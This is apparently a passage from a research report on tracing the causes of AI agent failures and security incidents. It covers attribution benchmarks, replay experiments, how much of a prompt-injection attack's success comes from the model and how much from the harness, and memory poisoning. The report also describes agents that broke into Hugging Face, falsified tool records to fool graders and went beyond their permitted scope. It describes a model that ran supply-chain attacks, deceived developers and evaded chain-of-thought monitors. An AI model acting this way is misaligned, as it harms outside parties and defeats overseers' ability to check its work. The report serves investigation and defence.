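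A residual of 0 is harder to interpret. It can mean that one agent did everything, as in the last row. But it would also be 0 if the leak had needed one essential agent plus either of two interchangeable ones, because only removing the essential agent would have prevented the leak. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in mixed cases like this. Companies also run duplicate agents for reliability, so investigators can't tell from a high residual alone whether someone tried to hide who did what.

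HANSARD is a proposed design that its inventors call "an architecture, not a system", and they have not tested it on an incident. Its formulas also depend on knowing what would have happened without each agent, which the examples above assumed. Researchers have tried to find this out for real runs by reading the record or rerunning the case.

### Reading the record: Who&When

Failure attribution means identifying which component, and which step, caused a failed run. Much of the research has followed the approach of Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents working on multi-step research questions. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, and 126 from CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team for each task.

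Experts read each log and marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They also marked the agent that took that step, and settled their answers over several rounds of discussion. Nobody corrected the marked steps and reran the system, so the labels are informed opinions about a but-for cause.

The benchmark's creators then asked language models to find the same step in three ways. In the "all at once" method, the model read the whole log and named the agent and the step. In the "step by step" method, it read the log from the beginning and decided after each step whether the decisive error had just occurred. In the "binary search" method, it decided which half of the log contained the error, then repeated this with that half until one step was left.

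Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compare these methods with random guessing and with their own method, EMFA. Some of their figures for earlier methods come from published results and others from their own reruns.

| Method | Magentic-One, agent | Magentic-One, step | CaptainAgent, agent | CaptainAgent, step |
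|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| All at once | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| Step by step | 34.3% | 6.9% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Binary search | 36.2% | 6.9% | 30.1% | 16.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The original methods could often identify the right agent, especially when the model was given the whole log, but they were very poor at finding the step that caused the failure. On the CaptainAgent runs, random guessing found that step slightly more often than any of the three methods did.

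### What a fuller record adds

The logs were part of the problem because they recorded what each agent wrote but not what it had been given to read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that a developer could not reliably identify the cause from such a log in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. If an agent repeats a false figure, for example, its output alone doesn't show whether it invented the figure or copied it from another agent.

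The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. It records the full input, output and tool results of each step and includes a description of the system. Given all of this, a model that could look through the trace on its own identified the component responsible for the failure in 66% of cases and the step in 30%. With only the outputs, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Removing just the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, so most of the improvement in step accuracy came from knowing what each agent had read.

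Chen and colleagues report a 76% relative gain in step accuracy, but even with the full record the model picked the wrong step more than two-thirds of the time. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, where the model located 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. This is probably because a bad early plan may cause no visible trouble until much later.

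People don't always agree on the answer either. Before discussing the difficult cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators scored 0.72 for agreement on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues against treating the task as a search for one correct label, and introduces a benchmark that allows for several experts' views and includes their reasons.

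Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of the decisive step. TraceElephant's annotators looked for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invented a fact and a later agent was supposed to check it but didn't catch the mistake, they blamed the checker, because the mistake could still have been caught until then. Under Who&When's definition, the agent that invented the fact would be to blame, because its mistake was the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run.

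In EchoLeak, the classifier was the earliest part that could have stopped the leak, and the list of approved sites was the last. The cause would therefore seem to be the classifier under Who&When's rule and the list under TraceElephant's, and under neither would it be the model, which came in between. Both parts are Microsoft's software, but the rules agree on that only because of where the checks happened to be in the sequence. Choosing a rule partly means judging who ought to have done what, and measuring accuracy can't settle that choice.

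### Errors that researchers planted

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion about what caused a failure by creating the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to Who&When, starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to some step and inserts an error there. It contains 12,326 failed runs drawn from 26 other benchmarks. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses part of the collection, it includes only runs in which the inserted error changed the result from success to failure. This is much better evidence of what caused the failure than an expert's reading of the log.

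Planted errors seem easier to find. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports a test in which models saw 30 numbered steps and had to name the one with the inserted error. GPT-4.1 was right 58.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 57.2%, compared with about 3% for guessing. When they were wrong, they mostly chose a step after the error, where its effects were showing. When the prompt also asked for the agent and the kind of error, both models nearly always named the right agent but got all three answers right in only about a quarter of cases.

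*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". High scores on these runs are weak evidence that attribution would work as well on real incidents, which are much longer. Runs in the collection average only 7.5 steps, while OpenAI's agents worked on their second message board for about five days. An error that someone inserted into a run may also be easier to spot than one that arose from an agent's own misunderstanding.

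### The best methods of 2026

EMFA, in the last row of the table above, turns the log into a map of which steps used information from which others. It then traces the final mistake backwards, looks for loops in which the agents made no progress, and picks out up to four steps that may have caused the failure. The last stage is called "counterfactual verification", but it is only a language model's prediction of whether correcting each of these steps would have made the run succeed.

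Liao and colleagues report the best step accuracy on Who&When, at 32.8% and 50.0%. On the Magentic-One runs, the lead over the next-best method is 3.45 percentage points, or two runs out of 58. The labels are expert opinions, so a high score means that a method agrees with the experts, who may have been wrong about the cause.

Models trained for the task do better on some tests. *AgenTracer*, an earlier project, produced training data by replaying failed runs and by planting faults. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested a trained model on that data, and the model identified the right agent in 81.0% of cases and the right step in 63.3%. The best earlier method scored 75.2% and 52.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model not trained for the task, scored 54.3% and 32.7%. These figures aren't comparable with EMFA's because the runs are different.

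MegaRCA-Mix, a test from the data company Scale AI, comes closest to addressing who is responsible. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 failed runs in which people marked the first error with consequences and what was at fault, such as the model, the harness, the environment or the grader (the program that scores the result). The typical record has 286,000 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 2,400 in the CaptainAgent part of Who&When.

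With records this long, a model tends to settle on the first plausible explanation. Raj and colleagues therefore told models, over three further rounds, to challenge their answers and look at evidence they had not yet read. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 0.471 to 0.608 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missing answers. When told only to reconsider, the model scored 0.479. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 under either instruction, so it isn't clear that looking for new evidence caused its improvement.

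The method also has a drawback on short records. Once a model had read nearly everything, further rounds often changed its answer from right to wrong. An investigator who keeps asking "are you sure?" may get a different answer that no new evidence supports.

### Whether the marked step made any difference

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked whether the steps that models mark as mistakes lower the chance of success. They took failed runs by two agents on software repair tasks, restarted the agent from successive points in each run, and estimated how often it succeeded from each point. If an agent succeeds in six attempts out of ten when restarted just before a step, but only one in ten when restarted just after it, that step removed most of the agent's chance of success. If the rate is the same before and after, the step had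 no effect on that chance.

In one study, four leading models marked the mistakes in 107 failed runs. The chance of success did not fall at 66% of the marked steps, and only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Models from different companies agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. The two newest models also reported mistakes in runs that had succeeded, one in 8 of 10 and the other in all 10.

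This is strong evidence against treating a model's reading of a log as proof of the cause, but some of the marked steps may still have done harm. If an agent makes the same mistake nearly every time it reaches a certain point, its chance of success is already close to zero before the mistake and hardly falls afterward. The test compares the step with what the same agent would otherwise have done, which in this case is nearly always the same mistake.

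Looking for the step where the chance of a safe outcome drops gives an odd result for prompt injection. If a model almost always obeys hidden instructions, the chance drops when the email containing them enters its input, not when the model obeys, so the email looks like the cause and the model's response looks harmless. A model that obeyed only half the time would appear more responsible, although it is safer. To measure the model's own contribution, an investigator has to compare it with a different model given the same input.

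### Running the case again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody should claim an agent failed because of something in its history without running the counterfactual or using a method that such runs have validated. A reader of a log can see that two things occurred together, but not that one caused the other. Under a similar rule in HANSARD, an account based only on reading the trace can suggest a hypothesis but can't support a claim about the cause.

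In a replay, the investigator restores the system to a moment before the failure, changes one thing, lets the agent continue, and compares the result with an unchanged run. To test whether EchoLeak's email caused the leak, the investigator would restore Copilot to the moment before the employee's question and run it with and without the email. Because a model's output is partly random, the investigator would need to repeat both versions many times. If the data leaks in 40 of 50 runs with the email and in none of 50 without it, the email was almost certainly a cause.

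Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four changes that an investigator can make to what an agent has read:

- correct an earlier error
- insert an error that did not occur
- replace the history with harmless text of the same length
- keep the words the same but attribute them to someone else

One experiment they cite used the last method. Researchers took false statements that a model had made in its own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or the system's memory. The model was then 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct them openly. Since the wording was the same, the difference must have come from the apparent source, which reading the record could not have shown.

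Replaying a failed run with an edited record tests something different from replaying it with a changed environment. Suppose an agent deletes a database table and later exposes a backup while trying to repair the damage. If the investigator removes the deletion from the agent's history but leaves the table missing, the replay tests only the effect of what the agent had read. To learn whether the deletion led to the leak, the investigator has to restart the run from before the deletion.

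Several tools now replay failed runs in some form. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes one that replaces a step with a minimally corrected version and reruns everything after it. When no program can execute the later steps, a model predicts them, which has the same weakness as reading the record. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose a step again and measures how the range of outcomes shifts, but its author has validated it only on artificial examples with known answers. In Chen and colleagues' test, rerunning suspect steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, a small gain compared with that from fuller records. They reran single steps, so the result doesn't show the most that replay could achieve.

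A replay can also differ from the original run without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a system whose tools failed at random. They saved its state at 24 points, then restored each saved state five times and ran it on. The replays differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The five replays from each point always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. The saved state left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, so the replays had the same tool failures as each other but not as the original. Once the researchers saved that position too, every replay matched the original.

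The final score was the same in every case, so an investigator who checked only the outcome would have missed the problem. No language model was involved, and it is unknown whether such differences would change what a model does. The differences are still a good reason to compare a replay with the original run before trusting it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurements from such a comparison for any existing replay method.

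Security incidents can be hard to reproduce. Many companies use a model through its developer's servers, where exact replay may be impossible because the developer does not expose the random settings or has changed the model since. Sardianos and colleagues would make no claim about the cause if the model may have changed. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to reproduce. Irregular's models broke out in fewer than one in 10,000 simulations, so an investigator who started each run from the beginning might need tens of thousands of attempts to see it happen once. Starting just before the model found the open connection would help a great deal, if someone had saved the state at that point.

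Nobody can attack Hugging Face again to see what would have happened. An investigator can give the agents the recorded responses from its servers, but if an agent tries something new, there is no recorded response. The investigator then has to simulate the server, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

### From failed tasks to security failures

Nearly all of these experiments concern agents that got an answer wrong or failed to repair a program. In a security failure, the agent may still do its task perfectly. Copilot could have given the employee a useful summary while it leaked her data, and a research agent that breaks into a server may return the right figure. An investigator looking for the step that ruined the answer would find nothing wrong with either run. The investigator can use the same replay to test whether data left the company instead of whether the task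 failed, but accuracy figures from failed tasks may not hold for security failures.

Attackers also try to hide what they have done, as Aim's researchers did by telling Copilot not to mention their email, whereas nobody in the benchmarks was trying to hide the decisive step. A language model that reads the log of an attack also reads the attacker's text and could follow instructions in it, as Copilot did. Accuracy in reading the logs of attacks is therefore probably lower than the benchmark figures.

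The assumption that each failed run has a single decisive error transfers worst to security failures. It is a reasonable simplification when the failure is a wrong answer to a research question, and Who&When Pro makes it true by planting one error in each run. But when a product with several layers of protection is breached, more than one layer has usually failed. A benchmark that forces a choice among the classifier, the model and the filters would identify one cause of EchoLeak, which had at least four under the but-for test.

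The finding about fuller records probably carries over. An investigator needs to know what a model had read before judging what it did, and the public record of EchoLeak lacks that information. Because models are better at naming the component that failed than the step, a company deciding whom to call first can put some trust in a model's answer about which agent went wrong, but it shouldn't accuse anyone over a particular step until it has tested that step by replay.

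Some causes are not in the agents' record. A trace might show that an agent used a credential, but not why OpenAI's staff had given every agent the same one. The decision on June 27 to let the run continue doesn't appear in any agent's trace, although stopping the run that day would have ended the agents' access. Replaying the agents can show what a different decision would have prevented. To find out why people decided as they did, an investigator needs their messages, the rules they were working under and the information they had been given.

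## Separating the model's share from the surrounding software's

A replay tests one incident. To measure how much a model and a harness each contribute to failures in general, researchers run many tasks, change only the model or only the harness, and compare failure rates. Suppose Copilot had leaked data in 40 of 50 trials with GPT-4 and in 5 of 50 with another model. If nothing else had changed, the 35 extra leaks would be due to the choice of model.

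Changing only the model or only the harness is hard, because the tasks, tools, permissions, instructions and time limits all have to match, and models don't suit every harness equally well. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites evidence that developers' training can make their models perform worse in open-source harnesses. The result of a swap may therefore reflect how well the model and harness fit together as well as how safe each one is.

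### HarnessRisk

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, August 2026) tested 14 combinations of models and harnesses on 128 cases. In each case, a user gives the agent an ordinary task over three messages, and something the agent reads during the task, such as a web page or a setup guide, contains a malicious instruction. The mail, payment and account services are simulated. Four models ran in three open-source harnesses, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, and each combination attempted every case three times. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded.

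| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

(Two other models ran only in OpenClaw, where the rate was 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 75.6% for GPT-5.5.)

MiniMax M3 was the safest of the four models in OpenClaw and Hermes, but GLM-5.2 was the safest in Nanobot. The benefit of changing the model depends on the harness. Replacing DeepSeek-V4-Pro with GLM-5.2 makes almost no difference in OpenClaw, but it lowers the rate by more than 40 points in Hermes. No harness was the safest with every model. Of the harnesses, Hermes had the lowest rate with MiniMax M3 and the highest with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

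Bai and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the combination of model and harness rather than on the model alone. This is a fair reading, but the model still mattered a great deal. Kimi K2.6 had the highest rate in every harness. The four models ranged from 24% to 67% when averaged over the three harnesses, while the harnesses ranged from 33% to 55% when averaged over the models. The choice of model therefore made about twice as much difference as the choice of harness, though testing different models or harnesses could easily reverse that.

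The cases cover six phases of an agent's work: setting up the harness, installing extensions, routine tasks, saving information for later, high-stakes actions such as payments, and recovering from an incident. In all three harnesses, attacks succeeded most often during setup. In one setup case, the user asks the agent to configure a search index, and the configuration file supplied with the task contains instructions to store an access token in plain text and share the index with the whole workspace. The user has authorized a settings change, so one unsafe value is easy to miss.

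OpenClaw also did badly on extensions and high-stakes actions, while Nanobot had more trouble when agents saved information for later. In those cases, an agent often recognised material as suspicious but saved it after the user later described it as trusted. Bai and colleagues attribute such failures to both the model and the harness, because neither kept track of where the material had come from.

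Recognising an attack often didn't stop it. MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw pointed out a specific danger in 97.9% of runs, but the attack succeeded in 31.2%, so both happened in at least 29% of runs. A harness that paused at such warnings might have prevented some of these attacks, depending on whether the warning came before the harmful action.

The three harnesses differ in their system prompts, tools and memory, so the results don't show which of these differences mattered. Bai and colleagues warn against treating them as controlled estimates of a harness's effect. A low attack rate can also mean that the agent never got far enough to do harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 94.5% of the users' tasks in OpenClaw but only 80% in Nanobot, which may explain part of its lower attack rate there. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged the runs, and on a sample it agreed with fixed checks of whether the attack had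 succeeded only 89.7% of the time, so small gaps in the table mean little.

### Commercial coding agents

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, made a similar comparison using commercial coding agents. Their 155 cases hide the attack in a "skill", a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work, or in the files around it. A program written for each case then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Two models ran in both Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with these rates of attack success:

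| Model | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 33.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 34.2% |

With GLM-5.1, moving from Codex to Claude Code prevented 26 of the 78 successful attacks, while with MiniMax-M2.7 the same move added one. MiniMax-M2.7 completed only about a fifth of its tasks in either harness, so it may have avoided some attacks because it made little progress.

Most public comparisons of products change both the model and the harness at once. In the same study, attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases against Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 and in 41.8% against Codex running GPT-5.5. A customer choosing between these two combinations can use that result, but it doesn't show whether the model or the harness makes Anthropic's product safer. The 33.5% rate for GLM-5.1 in Claude Code suggests that Opus 4.6 accounts for much of the difference. Measuring how much of the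 26-point gap comes from the harness would require running Opus 4.6 in Codex or GPT-5.5 in Claude Code.

Jin and colleagues also tested narrower changes on 60 of the cases by adding protections to each product. Written safety rules lowered attack success in Codex, but the agent completed fewer tasks. In Claude Code, guardrails on tool calls blocked several risky actions without lowering the overall attack success rate. Blocking some dangerous actions is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail made the product safer.

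### OpenAI's production harness

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without much of the software that surrounds OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the production Codex harness and system prompt could reduce this rate to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts it uses to evaluate research models.

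This is less than 1% of the baseline rate, not of all runs. For example, if a model had compromised outside systems in 40% of baseline runs, the production rate would be below 0.4%. OpenAI gives neither rate. The same report mentions a drop of more than a hundredfold with the ChatGPT harness, so it is unclear whether the company tested one product or two.

A drop this large is good evidence that the surrounding software can restrain a badly behaved model. But OpenAI tested its own models, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its customers were never exposed to the same danger. It also changed the harness and the system prompt together, and the Codex prompts encourage the model to stay within bounds, so part of the improvement may depend on how well OpenAI had trained the model to follow them.

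### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK AI Security Institute has done the opposite experiment, comparing three OpenAI models in the same simulated security test with the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs by tampering with software that other people would install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

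This is strong evidence that the models differ, and OpenAI's result doesn't contradict it. A good harness might bring both Astra and Sol close to zero, but Astra would still be more dangerous wherever the harness failed or a customer removed it.

Some of the gap may reflect ability, since the figures count completed attacks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a later test in which Astra took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Sol may therefore have started some supply-chain attacks that it couldn't finish. Counting attempts would better separate willingness from ability. The institute counted attempts to cheat in other tests. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

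The test conditions also affected what Astra did. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval. A reply of "no" might have lowered Astra's rate, but it couldn't have changed the rates of Sol and GPT-5.5, which never asked. The institute also warns that a model may behave differently if it notices signs that it is in a simulation.

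The instructions are also a factor, along with the model and the harness. When the institute rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. In the institute's July runs on the live internet, the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use their internet access. OpenAI reports that the institute thinks this may have contributed to the unsanctioned actions.

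OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. One test, which draws on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI found that, without production safeguards, Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or otherwise misaligned actions in simulated browsing and office work.

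OpenAI was promoting Astra when it published these results, so the institute's test deserves more weight as an independent check. Still, both sets of results could be accurate, because a model might have learned to give up on an impossible task without learning to leave a promising target alone. The model's share of the risk would then vary with the task, even if the harness stayed the same.

### Why the split depends on a convention

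A hypothetical company measures how often its assistant leaks data with an old and a new model, each in a bare and a hardened harness. Even exact failure rates for all four combinations would not settle how to divide responsibility between the model and the harness.

| | Bare harness | Hardened harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 2% |
| New model | 10% | 1% |

Making both changes lowers the rate by 29 percentage points, but the split between model and harness depends on which change comes first. If the company replaces the model first, the rate falls from 30% to 10%, so the model accounts for 20 points and the harness for the other 9. If the company hardens the harness first, the rate falls to 2%, so the harness accounts for 28 points and the model for only 1.

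One solution is to average the two orders:

- Model: (20 + 1) ÷ 2 = 10.5 points
- Harness: (9 + 28) ÷ 2 = 18.5 points

These are Shapley values, which HANSARD uses to divide harm among agents. They add up to 29 and treat both orders equally, but the average is only a convention. In effect, 1 point of the improvement requires the new model, 9 require the hardened harness, and either change alone would achieve the remaining 19. Averaging splits those 19 points equally, and no experiment could show that an equal split is correct. Someone who thinks builders must plan for a model's known weaknesses could assign all 19 to the harness, while someone who thinks the developer should not have sold such a model could assign them all to the model.

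The model's share also changes if the company counts in multiples instead of points. The new model cuts leaks to a third in the bare harness and to a half in the hardened one. The hardened harness cuts them to a fifteenth with the old model and to a tenth with the new one. Averaging these factors on a logarithmic scale, so that the shares still add up, gives the model about 26% of the improvement, compared with 36% when counting in points.

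The result also depends on which replacements the company tests. Either a model that never obeyed hidden instructions or a harness with no way to send data out might have removed all 30 points by itself. Deciding how good the replacement should be means deciding what was reasonable to expect from the developer or the builder.

The four rates are useful without any such division. Of every 30 leaks with the old model and the bare harness, the hardened harness would have prevented at least 28 and the new model at least 20. Either change would probably have prevented any particular leak, so both omissions are likely but-for causes. The company can also see that it should harden the harness first, and that replacing the model afterwards would lower the leak rate by only one more percentage point.

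### What public reports leave out

All these comparisons require running the system repeatedly, but outsiders often have only a user's description of what went wrong. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 public GitHub issue reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They could not fully separate the model's failures from the harness's because the reports rarely included a trace. As a first step, they examined 15 failures by hand and attributed nine to the model and six to the harness.

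This sample is much too small to settle the proportion. Even if the 15 had been chosen at random, the result would be compatible with a model share from about 36% to 80%. The sample also covers only the three most common contributing factors. Al Hasan and Biswas had excluded six agent frameworks because most of their reports concerned problems with the tools, so model failures are probably overrepresented in the collection.

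Al Hasan and Biswas's categories are also debatable. They count reasoning errors as failures of the model and unauthorized operations as failures of the harness, but an unauthorized operation normally happens only when the model requests it and the harness allows it.

In one report, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code without modifying anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The model may have ignored the instruction, or the harness may have dropped it from a long conversation before the model took that step. An investigator would need the model's full input at that step to tell which. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the harness and the model's provider can each add to that input, so it can be hard to reconstruct even in a planned test. The developer could question the agent, but its account may not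 be reliable, since it claimed to have undone the change when it had not.

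## Whether the model's own explanation is evidence

A developer whose coding agent has changed a forbidden file can look for the reason in the chain of thought the model wrote before it acted, or ask the agent afterwards why it made the change. Only the chain of thought could have influenced the action, because it was part of the text from which the model produced that action.

When a user told an agent to "clean up old branches", it tried to delete branches on a remote server. If the agent had written beforehand that the user probably meant only the local copies, but that it would delete the remote ones too, that would suggest it had understood a limit and ignored it. If it had written that the user wanted every old branch gone, a misunderstanding would be more likely. If it had mentioned a project file that told agents to delete remote branches, the investigator would want to know who wrote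 the file.

An agent questioned after a failure usually has little to go on except the conversation, so its answer may be no better than another reader's guess. Any attacker's text still in the conversation can also affect the answer. The EchoLeak email, for example, told Copilot not to mention the email. Questioning is more useful as an experiment, in which an investigator gives the same request to a hundred fresh copies of the model and asks each one which branches the request covers. If 60 of them include remote branches, the wording probably misled the agent. Customers may have no better option, since developers often withhold the full chain of thought from them.

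### What the agents wrote during the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face is the best case for reading chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues could identify the automated scorer as the main motive only because they had read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see.

The agents' reasoning is also the evidence that many of them knew they were breaking the rules. The investigators used an AI model to check between 10 and 30 transcripts and found none in which an agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. In one case, an agent with access to someone's email account asked the other agents whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

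These agents don't seem to have written their chains of thought for an audience. They worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made no apparent effort to change their chains of thought, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" This makes the reasoning more credible, much as a private note that incriminates its writer is usually better evidence than a statement to the police.

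The agents' reasoning also exposed their tampering. OpenAI reports that agents sometimes tried to alter their outputs and message logs to hide from an automated grader how they had obtained a flag, and that they were "highly explicit" about this in their reasoning. According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, that about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained falsified tool results. Both could be right if the graders and monitors use a different copy of the record. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they do not discuss the difference. The falsified results they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

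The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Its summaries may be too charitable because it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

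### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

A model's chain of thought often doesn't mention what changed its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study of reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which found faithfulness rates as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure of less than 20%, probably from the same study. At a rate of 25%, if a hint changed the answer in 100 cases, the chain of thought would not mention the hint in 75 of them.

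Reasoning can also be convincing without having produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes two tests for this. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, and necessary if the model did not get the answer directly from the prompt. If a model settles on an answer first and then writes a good argument for it, the reasoning can appear sufficient, but it is not necessary. Researchers who examined models' internal signals have found such cases, in which a model settled on its answer early but kept writing out its reasoning.

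These results are a reason to doubt that a model's explanation mentions everything that influenced it, but they do much less to discredit an admission. If Copilot's chain of thought had not mentioned the EchoLeak email, the email could still have caused the leak. But if an agent writes that a server is off limits and then attacks it, the model clearly had that information, even if we don't know why the agent went ahead.

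It is unclear how well results from short questions apply to long attacks. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* plants errors in a model's reasoning to see whether they change what follows, and argues that the reasoning's importance depends on the task's difficulty. A model may answer an easy question without written reasoning, but an agent that breaks into a server over many steps presumably needs it to keep track of them, which is a reason to expect more faithful reasoning in serious incidents. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study that found reasoning to be frequently unfaithful in natural settings too.

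None of these experiments tests an explanation that someone requests later. *Lie to Me* also cites the closest evidence, a finding that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than its visible output. If the visible answer already leaves out influences that appear in the reasoning, an explanation written for an investigator seems unlikely to be more complete.

Chains of thought may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well the chain of thought can be monitored compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI's explanation that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehavior.

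OpenAI also found that models like Astra could evade its monitors, but mostly in tests where OpenAI had told them to try. It had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text. So there is little evidence that Astra conceals its reasons without being asked to. Still, anyone investigating an incident involving Astra should expect to learn less from its reasoning than investigators learned from that of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

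Astra uses a "looped" design, which repeats part of the model's internal computation before the model writes the next piece of text. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that their greater worry is that other companies might take this method further, until people can no longer read the steps of a model's reasoning at all.

### When poisoned memory looks like a bad model

Even an accurate explanation can lead an investigator to blame the wrong part of the system. Many agents store notes and retrieve them in later sessions. Suppose an attacker plants a note saying that company policy requires customers' account numbers in every summary. The agent retrieves the note, writes that it is following company policy, and includes the numbers. The agent has accurately stated its reason, but an investigator who knows that no such policy exists may decide that the model made the policy up, and ask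 the developer to retrain the model.

*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) compares two systems, each with three agents that share a memory. In one, the memory contains a planted note, which the agents trust, so they include a prohibited identifier in their output. In the other, the memory is clean, but someone has trained one or more of the agents to include the identifier equally often. In either case, retraining changes how a model responds to a given input but leaves the memory unchanged. If the note was the cause, the next model to read it may include the identifier too.

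An investigator can tell the two systems apart by replacing the note with harmless text and running the agents again. The violations should stop in the first system and continue in the second. *MemAudit* (2026) describes a tool that does something similar after a failure. It estimates how much each stored note contributed to the harmful behavior, looks for notes that don't fit the rest, and ranks the suspicious ones for removal. In tests on question answering and longer interactive tasks, removing those notes made attacks succeed much less often.

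A harmful note doesn't prove that an outsider planted it. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers prompted 11 leading models to pursue bad goals, such as gaining power or undermining oversight, and found that agents could pass these goals on to later sessions through their own notes. This worked in 71% of runs, and in 34% when an AI auditor checked the memory. Without the memory tool, agents wrote the goal to a file in 74% of sessions, and it carried over in 11% of runs. Weaker models could also pass goals to more capable ones, so the model that does the damage may not be the one that wrote the note. These figures don't show how often this would happen if the models weren't prompted to pursue bad goals.

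To decide whether poisoning or a fault in the model was the cause, an investigator therefore has to find out who wrote the note and how the agent came to rely on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recommends identifying the step at which stored material changed its role, for example when text an agent had only read became an instruction it followed.

### Correct answers without support

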